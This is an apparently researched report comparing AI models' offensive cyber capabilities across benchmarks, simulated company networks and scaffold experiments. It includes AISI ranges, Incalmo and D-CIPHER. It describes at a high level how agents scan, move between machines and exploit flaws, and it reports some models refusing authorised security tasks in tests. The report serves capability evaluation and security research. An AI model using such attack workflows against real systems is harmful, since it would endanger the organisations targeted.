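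Refusals also distort CyberBench's ranking. Some providers' models decline security tasks even in an authorised test, and Vals AI counts each refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4%, 20 points below the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. A second entry for Opus 5.5, labelled "CVP", scored 74.6%. The label probably refers to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41.1% in runs that averaged four minutes, compared with 12 minutes for GPT-6 Sol. Its short runs are also consistent with refusals but don't prove them.

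Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a company that wants to know how a product will behave for an ordinary customer, but it is a misleading measure of what a model can do. It also favours open-weight models, whose users can remove refusals. CAISI avoids most of this problem by testing closed models with system-level safeguards off. The easier goal of causing a crash better explains why Kimi K3 scores close to GPT-6 Sol. Refusals do not explain it, because GPT-6 Sol evidently completed most of its tasks.

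Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, follow the same pattern. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on three security benchmarks. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which an agent must trigger a known flaw, and ExploitGym has 869 in which it must build a working exploit. The ExploitGym scores are the number of tasks solved, and the others are percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
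|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is within the margin of error for a single run. On ExploitGym, it solved about half as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol in two hours and slightly less than half as many in six hours. The headline of Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) fits the CyberGym result much better than the ExploitGym one.

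These figures come from the developer and do not hold the scaffold fixed for every model. For CyberGym, Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with no time limit. CyberGym's public leaderboard did not list GLM-5.3 on 18 August, four days after the launch, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai also labels the Fable 5 results "w/ fallback", so another model may have handled some requests. The comparison between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is more informative about training, because Z.ai built both on the same base model and attributes all the gains to post-training.

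### The gap measured in months

*Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in hacking as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. Epoch AI's latest general estimate is shorter, at an average of four months for the best open-weight models from January to May 2026.

| Source | Area | Open-weight models | Lag |
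|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

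CAISI based its two July figures on the release dates of the closed models it judged most similar to GLM-5.2, which were GPT-5.2 in general capability and Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was further behind in general capability than in hacking, the opposite of what Epoch AI's two figures suggest. Epoch AI's estimates cover different months and different models, and its general figure predates GLM-5.3. The evidence does not establish that open-weight models lag more in hacking than in other areas.

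The methods differ too. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the hacking index adds 34 security benchmarks to the group's general index. Its formula resembles CAISI's:

$$\text{predicted score} = \sigma(\alpha_b[C_m - D_b])$$

Here $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The extra term, $\alpha_b$, lets some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. But each model still has only one ability within the index, so the index has the same limitation as CAISI's $\theta$. The general index also doesn't hold the scaffold fixed, since it combines Epoch AI's own tests with outside leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI warns that the developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case the true gap is larger.

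### Knowledge of security and the ability to use it

GPQA Diamond tests science rather than security, so a model that does well on it and badly on ExploitBench may know less about hacking than about science. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* covers only security. The models it tested in 2025 scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in attack-and-defence contests, in which an agent must protect its own services while breaking into an opponent's. On robotic systems, their success rate was around 22%.

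This is better evidence that knowing about attacks is different from carrying them out. But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, and its contest result depends partly on the opponent. Contest results also depended on the scaffold, and the best pairings of model and scaffold improved them by up to 2.6 times. The drop from 70% to 20–40% describes the models as a group. To show that models with equal knowledge can differ in hacking ability, evaluators would need two models with the same score on security questions and different scores on hacking tasks. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't provide that comparison because it includes no test of security knowledge.

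### Whether one scaffold is fair to every model

Even when every model uses the same scaffold, it may suit some models better than others. Lee and Brumley tested this by adding automatic reminders to submit work, focus on achievable goals near the end of a run, and continue after stopping early. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, while technical failures that ended its runs early became about three times as common. Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution on 16 flaws, down from 18.

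In Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 reached arbitrary code execution on one flaw, which it had not done in the plain scaffold, and the average cost per run fell from $51 to $10. The scaffold affected how far a model got and what it cost, but these changes were small compared with the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. AutoNudge, which CAISI used on ExploitBench, resembles one of these reminders, so CAISI's scores may also favour some models over others.

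Larger changes to the scaffold can have larger effects. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested two open-weight models on ExploitBench with up to 2,000 turns per run. In a plain ReAct scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro stopped on their own in 97% and 93% of runs. When the scaffold prompted them to continue and summarised their earlier work, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.1 to 4.9 marks out of 16, and MiMo's from 3.0 to 5.4. Unused turns can therefore mean that an agent stopped too soon, although Lee and Brumley took them as a sign that the budget was not the obstacle.

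On the 21 flaws where Mythos Preview had reached arbitrary code execution, MiMo scored 32.4% in the plain scaffold and 67.0% with the best method for managing its context. The plain scaffold therefore understated MiMo's ability on these tasks by about half. MiMo's higher score also exceeded the 58.6% that Kang and colleagues calculated for GPT-5.5 from Lee and Brumley's data. But GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns and lacked the improved context management, so it might have gained as much from the same setup.

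## Simulated network attacks

ExploitBench and the CTF collections each test one part of an attack. In a real intrusion, attackers also have to work out how the network fits together, choose which machine to try next, and use what they find on one machine to get into another. Cyber ranges include that work, so they come closer to a whole intrusion than the other kinds of test. But they take months to build, and few exist. Much of the evidence comes from three AISI ranges: The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy.

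### The Last Ones

The Last Ones imitates the network of a small company with weak security. The agent starts with access to the network and must go from exploring it to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that the 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Real networks are often harder to attack than The Last Ones. UK AISI and CAISI point out that it has no active defenders or defensive software, that agents aren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms, and that its designers planted a route for the attacker to find. An agent can try again after a mistake that defenders would have detected, so it can recover from more of its errors than it could in a monitored network.

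Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, ran seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on the range. With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Larger budgets helped too. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, and the operator needed no technical skill to get that gain. Progress was roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps:

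$$N(T) \approx a + b\log_{10}T$$

Here $N$ is the average number of steps completed, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an average of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 at 100 million tokens, which makes $b$ about 6. For Opus 4.6, using ten times as many tokens added about six steps, while 18 months of progress in models added about eight. But if the pattern continued, Opus 4.6 would need a billion tokens to average about 22 steps.

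Folkerts and colleagues saw no sign of progress levelling off. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, later found that only three of the five models in AISI's data were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off after completing few steps, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing many, partly because a run that has completed all 32 steps cannot gain any more.

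Step counts can exaggerate how much of the attack an agent has done. The best run in Folkerts and colleagues' tests completed 22 of 32 steps, but those steps account for only about six of the 14 hours that the team estimated an expert would need for the whole attack. (AISI's later reports raise the total to 20 hours.) By the original estimate, an expert would average about 16 minutes per step on the first 22 steps and about 48 on the last ten.

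In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It finished in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps.

### Open-weight models on short tasks and on the range

In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models on The Last Ones and 70 shorter tasks. The shorter tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering, cryptography and web exploitation. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 call for one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each shorter task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs of The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

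On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped further, from matching Opus 4.5 on the short tasks to doing worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than DeepSeek V4 Pro and not among the leading models for hacking.

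GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 perform equally well on the short hacking tasks, so a general lack of security knowledge probably does not explain the gap on the range. A lack of more specific knowledge could still explain it, because only eight of the short tasks are at expert level, and moving from machine to machine through a company network may take skills that the short tasks barely test. The tighter token limit on the short tasks does not explain the difference between the short-task and range results. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

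GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the range with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If small errors had been building up faster in GLM-5.2's runs, it would probably have fallen behind sooner, so this suggests that something around step 11 was particularly difficult for it. But the curves are averages, and individual runs may have stopped at different places. AISI left open whether GLM-5.2 lacked skill or the ability to sustain a long attack, and the curves don't resolve this.

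AISI also treated the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had only a few ranges, although results on the other ranges were broadly similar. One hard step can stop a model from completing the rest of a range, whereas failing one of the 70 short tasks barely changes the average. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Refusals were not a serious problem, and the open-weight models were much cheaper to run.

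Kimi K3, released in July 2026, got further, reaching step 17 on average and completing one run in ten. UK AISI and CAISI reported an average of 28.5 steps for the most capable US models, and the best results were six and seven complete runs out of ten.

How far Kimi K3 lags depends on the measure. It first finished the range about three months after Mythos Preview did, but by average steps completed it was roughly level with Opus 4.6, which was five months older. The average is probably the better guide, because the number of complete runs is noisy with only ten attempts. An agent with a 30% chance of finishing each run would finish at most one of ten about 15% of the time. Kimi K3's single success still shows that an open-weight model can carry out the whole attack without human help, at least on a weakly defended network.

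### Differences between closed models

Closed models can also score similarly on short tasks but differ on ranges. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview both scored close to 100% on the six longest tasks in the short set, each of which AISI estimates would take an expert at least eight hours. On the range The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished three of ten runs and Mythos Preview finished six, even though both models could use 40 times as many tokens as on the short tasks.

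The table shows results for runs of up to 100 million tokens. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Model | Average steps | Complete runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | AISI, April 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 22 | 3 of 10 | AISI, April 2026 |
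| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 |

The range must require something that the long puzzles do not, such as linking many steps or finding a way through an unfamiliar network, because the extra hours alone do not explain the drop in success. Under the half-life rule, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on ten-hour tasks should succeed about 90% of the time on 20-hour tasks, well above the three or six runs in ten seen on the range.

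Difficult short tasks do show some of the differences between models, though. On tasks for people with one to three years' experience, Mythos Preview scored just over 85%, about the same as GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* On expert-level tasks, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. At the time, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were also the only two models that had finished The Last Ones, so part of what looks like better endurance may be greater security skill.

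Results on Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial control systems, show that a failed run may be weak evidence about the skill being tested. In Folkerts and colleagues' tests, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the range's seven steps and never completed more than three. The earlier version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish, but AISI found that it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so the result was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of ten runs.

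#### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The figures in the table come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The first three rows are single tasks with one clear goal. CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage attacks. In FrontierCyber, the agent attacks current software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws.

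| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |

The models are close on two of the three kinds of single task, but GPT-6 Astra succeeds more than twice as often on the long scenarios. Some of the smaller gaps may be noise, because in Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored four to six points higher on the same three kinds of task (98%, 91% and 56%) than it did here. Even a small real gap would matter on a long attack, though. By the compounding formula, an agent that succeeds on 94% of steps completes a ten-step chain only 54% of the time.

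Irregular's figures can also be used to separate how many scenarios a model can solve from how often it solves them. In the earlier report, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. If every scenario counts equally, it succeeded on about 44% of its attempts at those seven. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once and averaged 59%, or about 66% on those nine. By this estimate, greater reliability contributed about as much to GPT-6 Astra's higher average as the ability to solve more scenarios. The split is only approximate, because the two sets of scenarios were not identical and bad luck may cause a model to fail every attempt at a scenario it can solve.

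FrontierCyber provides evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Neither model solved a challenge in the hardest of FrontierCyber's four difficulty classes.

### Zero Energy

On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The counts were 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to go unsolved for much longer.

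Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no planted route for the attacker. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company administers its corporate, management and research systems separately, and its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that protects individual computers. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no account on it, and must gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

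The successful runs required both endurance and skill. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. AISI reported that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The split between constant success and constant failure is also better explained by a step that GPT-5.6 Sol could not do than by small errors, which would normally allow a few runs to succeed.

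A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, which AISI did not intend. The results are therefore weaker evidence that the models could get into such a network from outside. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less affected, provided that older model had the same access.

AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and AISI noted that few organisations still run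 everything on their own premises. So far AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models, so they can't be used to measure how far behind open-weight models are.

### AgentCyberRange

AISI has not released The Last Ones, so outside researchers cannot repeat its tests. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers an independent check with ranges that anyone can download. The team, from Fudan University in Shanghai, built eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, of which 43 are on an attack route and the rest are decoys. Some networks have antivirus software, traps that record intruders, or an AI agent defending them. A separate test covers 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, which the agent must find and exploit from outside.

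Liu and colleagues gave each agent three attempts. Agents could take up to 500 actions on a network and 150 on a web application, with a two-hour limit for either. The table shows the share of targets that agents compromised.

| Model | Scaffold | Web flaws, average | Networks, average | Networks, any of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 14.6% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
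| Qwen-3.7-Max | Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 perform similarly on web flaws, but GPT-5.5 compromises twice as many targets on the simulated networks. This fits other evidence that closed models can differ more on long attacks. However, the models ran in different scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code, which may explain some of the gap.

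The comparison between closed and open-weight models is less consistent with AISI's findings. Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 all ran in Claude Code. On web flaws, Opus 4.7 scored nearly 1.8 times as high as either open-weight model, but on the networks its lead shrank to about three or four percentage points. If open-weight models were generally worse at long attacks, the lead should have grown. However, Liu and colleagues left 12 network runs out of Opus 4.7's score because it refused to continue them. The web test also doesn't measure only short tasks, since agents must explore an application before they can attack it.

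All six agents' results varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.5 compromised 31.7% of network targets in an average attempt but 43.9% in at least one of three attempts. On one machine, it failed with a standard attack tool in one attempt but succeeded in another by writing its own exploit.

Liu and colleagues also gave agents hints to see what limited them. On the web applications, telling agents which pages were vulnerable raised success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points, so finding the flaws was a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six interactions away. On the networks, a map of the machines did little to help several agents. With details of the specific weaknesses as well, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%.

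Many failures came from poor choices about where to look. Agents spent much of their effort on decoy machines. In one network, agents broke into the company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords they needed to get further. Liu and colleagues then gave the cases that no agent had solved to PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, with the same tools and budget. It also failed to search for the passwords, and it solved none of the cases.

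## Experiments that change the scaffold or the tools

Researchers measure what a scaffold contributes by keeping the model fixed and changing the software, tools or information around it. Some changes made almost no difference, while at the other extreme a model that had failed on most networks succeeded on nearly all of them. Much of this variation arises because some scaffolds only organise the model's work, while others contain security knowledge that the model would otherwise need.

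### Four scaffolds on Cybench

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran their two best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in four scaffolds on the 40 Cybench tasks. The standard scaffold prompted the model to reflect, plan and keep notes before each command. The action-only scaffold prompted it for only the command. The third sent the model's output to a pseudoterminal, which keeps its state between turns, so the model can type into a program that is already running. The fourth added web search. Each agent had three attempts, and the table gives its best results.

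| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unguided | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, subtask-guided | GPT-4o, unguided | GPT-4o, subtask-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Action-only | 15.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Pseudoterminal | 20.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Web search | 20.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |

One task is worth 2.5 points, so most of these differences amount to one to three tasks. In unguided runs, Claude captured one more flag with the pseudoterminal, while GPT-4o captured three fewer. When the agents worked through subtasks first, the pseudoterminal raised Claude's total from seven flags to 11. One of the 11 was for a task that had taken human teams over two hours. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a pseudoterminal or a search engine lets an agent do more but also complicates its job, so the benefit depends on how well the model uses it.

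Chance could explain much of the difference between scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, GPT-4o solved five tasks with one attempt and seven with three, so extra attempts alone changed its score about as much as most changes of scaffold did. A firmer result is that, whichever scaffold they used, neither model solved a task without guidance if the fastest human team had taken more than 11 minutes to solve it.

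### Incalmo

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) measured a much larger effect in *Incalmo*. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated company networks with 22 to 50 machines each. The agent has to steal files from a network or take full control of its key machines. An attack counts as a success if the agent reaches at least one of these targets in any of five trials, each lasting up to 75 minutes.

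The team first tried existing systems on ten of the networks. The best was a plain command line with a prompt that a security expert helped write. Even with this setup, between 47% and 90% of what the agents did was irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and the network. The agents also got many of the relevant steps wrong, and their context filled with long outputs, such as one of over 30,000 characters that was mostly file paths.

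With Incalmo, the model plans in terms of high-level tasks instead of writing these commands. The five tasks are scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining more privileges on a machine, searching it for information, and copying data out. Conventional programs carry out each task, using a library of known exploits when they need one. Other programs record what the agent has learned about the network, work out possible routes through it, and keep control of the machines it has taken over.

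Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo and on three with the command line. It succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks with Incalmo. It reached every target on only nine networks, and it missed targets on some of the others because it stopped after reaching the first one.

In the compounding formula, $P = p^n$, a scaffold like this reduces the number of steps, $n$, and can also raise the reliability of each step, $p$. An agent that gets each of 100 commands right 97% of the time finishes about 5% of its attacks. If the scaffold reduces the attack to 20 high-level tasks, each also 97% reliable, the agent finishes about 54%.

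Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo. When they replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. When they kept the tasks but stopped the model from consulting the network records and the route planner, it succeeded on one to five fewer networks. They also had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out tasks in place of the conventional programs. It failed on all three networks tested when it handled all five tasks, but succeeded on all three when it handled only the movement between machines. The compounding formula would predict that the attack could succeed with one component made less reliable but not with all five. However, the team also limited the model to ten interactions per task, which may have contributed to the failures.

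Incalmo's effect therefore comes partly from its exploit library, which supplies security skill that the model may lack, and not only from better organisation. But the tools would not have been enough without a model to choose among them. Caldera, an automated attack system with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, also made little progress on the ten networks.

The result is also specific to these networks. They contain only known flaws and have no defenders, and the same team built both the networks and the toolkit. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had made some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools.

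### A newer model with standard tools

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer model could do some of Incalmo's work itself in a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Working from a command line on Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped without finding its targets. With Incalmo, it took data from all 48 databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack with only the command line. It recognised a well-known flaw from memory and wrote a working exploit for it, a step that Incalmo had handled for Sonnet 3.5.

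Anthropic took this to suggest that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan the attack when software handled the details, but lacked technical knowledge and the ability to adapt when its first approach failed. By this account, the toolkit made up for weaknesses in both skill and reliability.

In *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) responded to the report by predicting that automatic exploitation would be a major change in cybersecurity. But Sonnet 4.5 could do only part of Incalmo's work itself. It succeeded in two of five trials on the Equifax simulation, and on five of nine ranges it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. The improvement was also gradual, since Sonnet 4 had already taken data from one Equifax database with a plain command line in Singer and colleagues' tests.

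Other functions have also moved from scaffolds into models. The 2024 Cybench prompt told models to reflect and plan before each command, which reasoning models now do without being told. On AISI's Zero Energy range, OpenAI's models built or repaired their own tools. So scaffold experiments go out of date quickly, because a gain measured on a 2024 model may come from help that a 2026 model no longer needs.

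### Tools, prompts and teams of agents

Researchers have run many scaffold experiments on NYU CTF Bench. Its 200 puzzles come from the 2017 to 2023 CSAW competitions, a university-level event run by students at New York University. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), the best agent in the benchmark's original paper used GPT-4 and solved ten of the 200 puzzles, or 5%.

Later scaffolds scored higher. EnIGMA, which gives a model interactive tools, reached 13.5%. D-CIPHER, which divides the work among a planner, an executor and an agent that writes the opening prompt, reached 19.0%. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) attributes the 5.5-point difference to D-CIPHER's division of labour, but the difference isolates the scaffold's effect only if both teams used the same model and settings.

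*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment with an extended version of D-CIPHER. The team tested ten models from seven providers on all 200 puzzles and also ran a factorial study, which varies several features in combination to separate their effects.

The most effective change was replacing Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, on the agent's machine with Kali Linux and more than 100 installed security tools. This raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, more than the seven-point gap between the two best models, Claude Opus 4.5 (59%) and Gemini 3 Pro (52%). When the right program is already installed, the agent has fewer steps to get wrong.

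Advice to the model was less useful. Automatically written prompts and tips for each category of puzzle often lowered scores when the agent already had good tools. In D-CIPHER, teams that used the same model as planner and executor consistently did better than teams that paired a strong model with a weak one, whichever of the two planned. Small models did plan successfully in Incalmo, probably because conventional programs carry out its plans, while D-CIPHER's plans go to another model that can make its own mistakes.

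These results allow a rough estimate of how much newer models contributed. D-CIPHER's best score rose from 19.0% to 59%. If better tools account for 9.5 of those 40 points, about 30 remain, and stronger models are the most likely explanation for most of them. However, the effects of tools and models may not simply add up, and the team made other changes to D-CIPHER. Newer models may also have seen solutions in their training data. Zhang and colleagues noted that in the benchmark's early tests, Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 finals but scored nothing in the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended.

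#### Sampling settings and CTFTiny

In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) varied D-CIPHER's temperature, top-p and maximum reply length. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and top-p excludes the least likely tokens altogether. To make such experiments affordable, the researchers selected 50 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench and named the smaller set CTFTiny.

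At D-CIPHER's default settings, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 76% of the 50 puzzles and GPT-4.1 solved 40%. The open-weight models did worse, with 28% for Qwen 3, 22% for DeepSeek V3 and 8% for Llama 4 Maverick. Scores differed widely even though the models shared a scaffold. Larger models did not always do better, since Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 64% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 48%.

Shao and colleagues also had a language model compare each run with an expert's solution. By this measure, the larger Gemini model worked more like an expert despite solving fewer puzzles. Across models, successful and failed runs scored similarly on exploring the target and understanding the flaw, but failed runs scored much lower on carrying out the exploit, working efficiently and adapting. This suggests that many agents could identify a program's flaw but could not complete an attack on it. The evidence is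 indirect because it relies on another model's judgement.

### The 2.6-fold difference in CAIBench

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* reports that a good match between model and scaffold can improve results in attack-and-defence contests by up to 2.6 times. The figure comes from 20-minute matches in which CAI, a scaffold made by Alias Robotics, played against four general coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Alias Robotics also led the work on the benchmark. CAI ran the company's own model, alias1, while each opponent ran a different one. Because the scaffold and the model changed together, the experiment cannot show which made the difference.

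The 2.6-fold figure also favours CAI because it compares CAI's best scores from four matches with each opponent's scores from a single match. On average, CAI took 69.6% of the available points, while Claude Code and Codex each took 42.6%, a ratio of about 1.6.

The matches used only two machines, both rated very easy. In a separate contest where both sides used CAI, alias1 had beaten GPT-5 on these two machines but on none of the other eight, of which it tied four and lost four. CAI's success against Codex, which ran a version of GPT-5, may therefore be due as much to the choice of machines as to the scaffold.

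### General-purpose agents against purpose-built ones

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, varied the scaffold more carefully. They chose 30 web-hacking puzzles with no published solutions and built three scaffolds. The simplest has one agent, the executor, which does everything. The next adds an evaluator, which reviews each action before the executor takes it and can send it back. The most complex also has a planner, which explores the target and writes a plan for the other two. They ran each scaffold three times on each puzzle, using GPT-5.

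| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Puzzles solved at least once | Puzzles solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Average cost per puzzle | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 of 30 | 12 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 | 5.6 minutes |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 14 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 | 13.3 minutes |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 16 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 | 15.4 minutes |

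The more complex scaffolds made GPT-5 more reliable but did not increase the number of puzzles it could solve. Its score on Rabanser and colleagues' outcome-consistency measure rose from 0.79 with the simplest scaffold to 0.91 with the most complex. The executor tended to lose focus and work through plausible but irrelevant ideas when it had no plan. Having a plan helped it finish in fewer steps and abandon failing plans sooner, but the extra agents nearly tripled the running time.

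Changing the model had a different effect. In the simplest scaffold, GPT-5 solved 19 puzzles at least once in three runs, compared with nine for GPT-4.1, so the newer model solved some puzzles that the older one never did in those runs.

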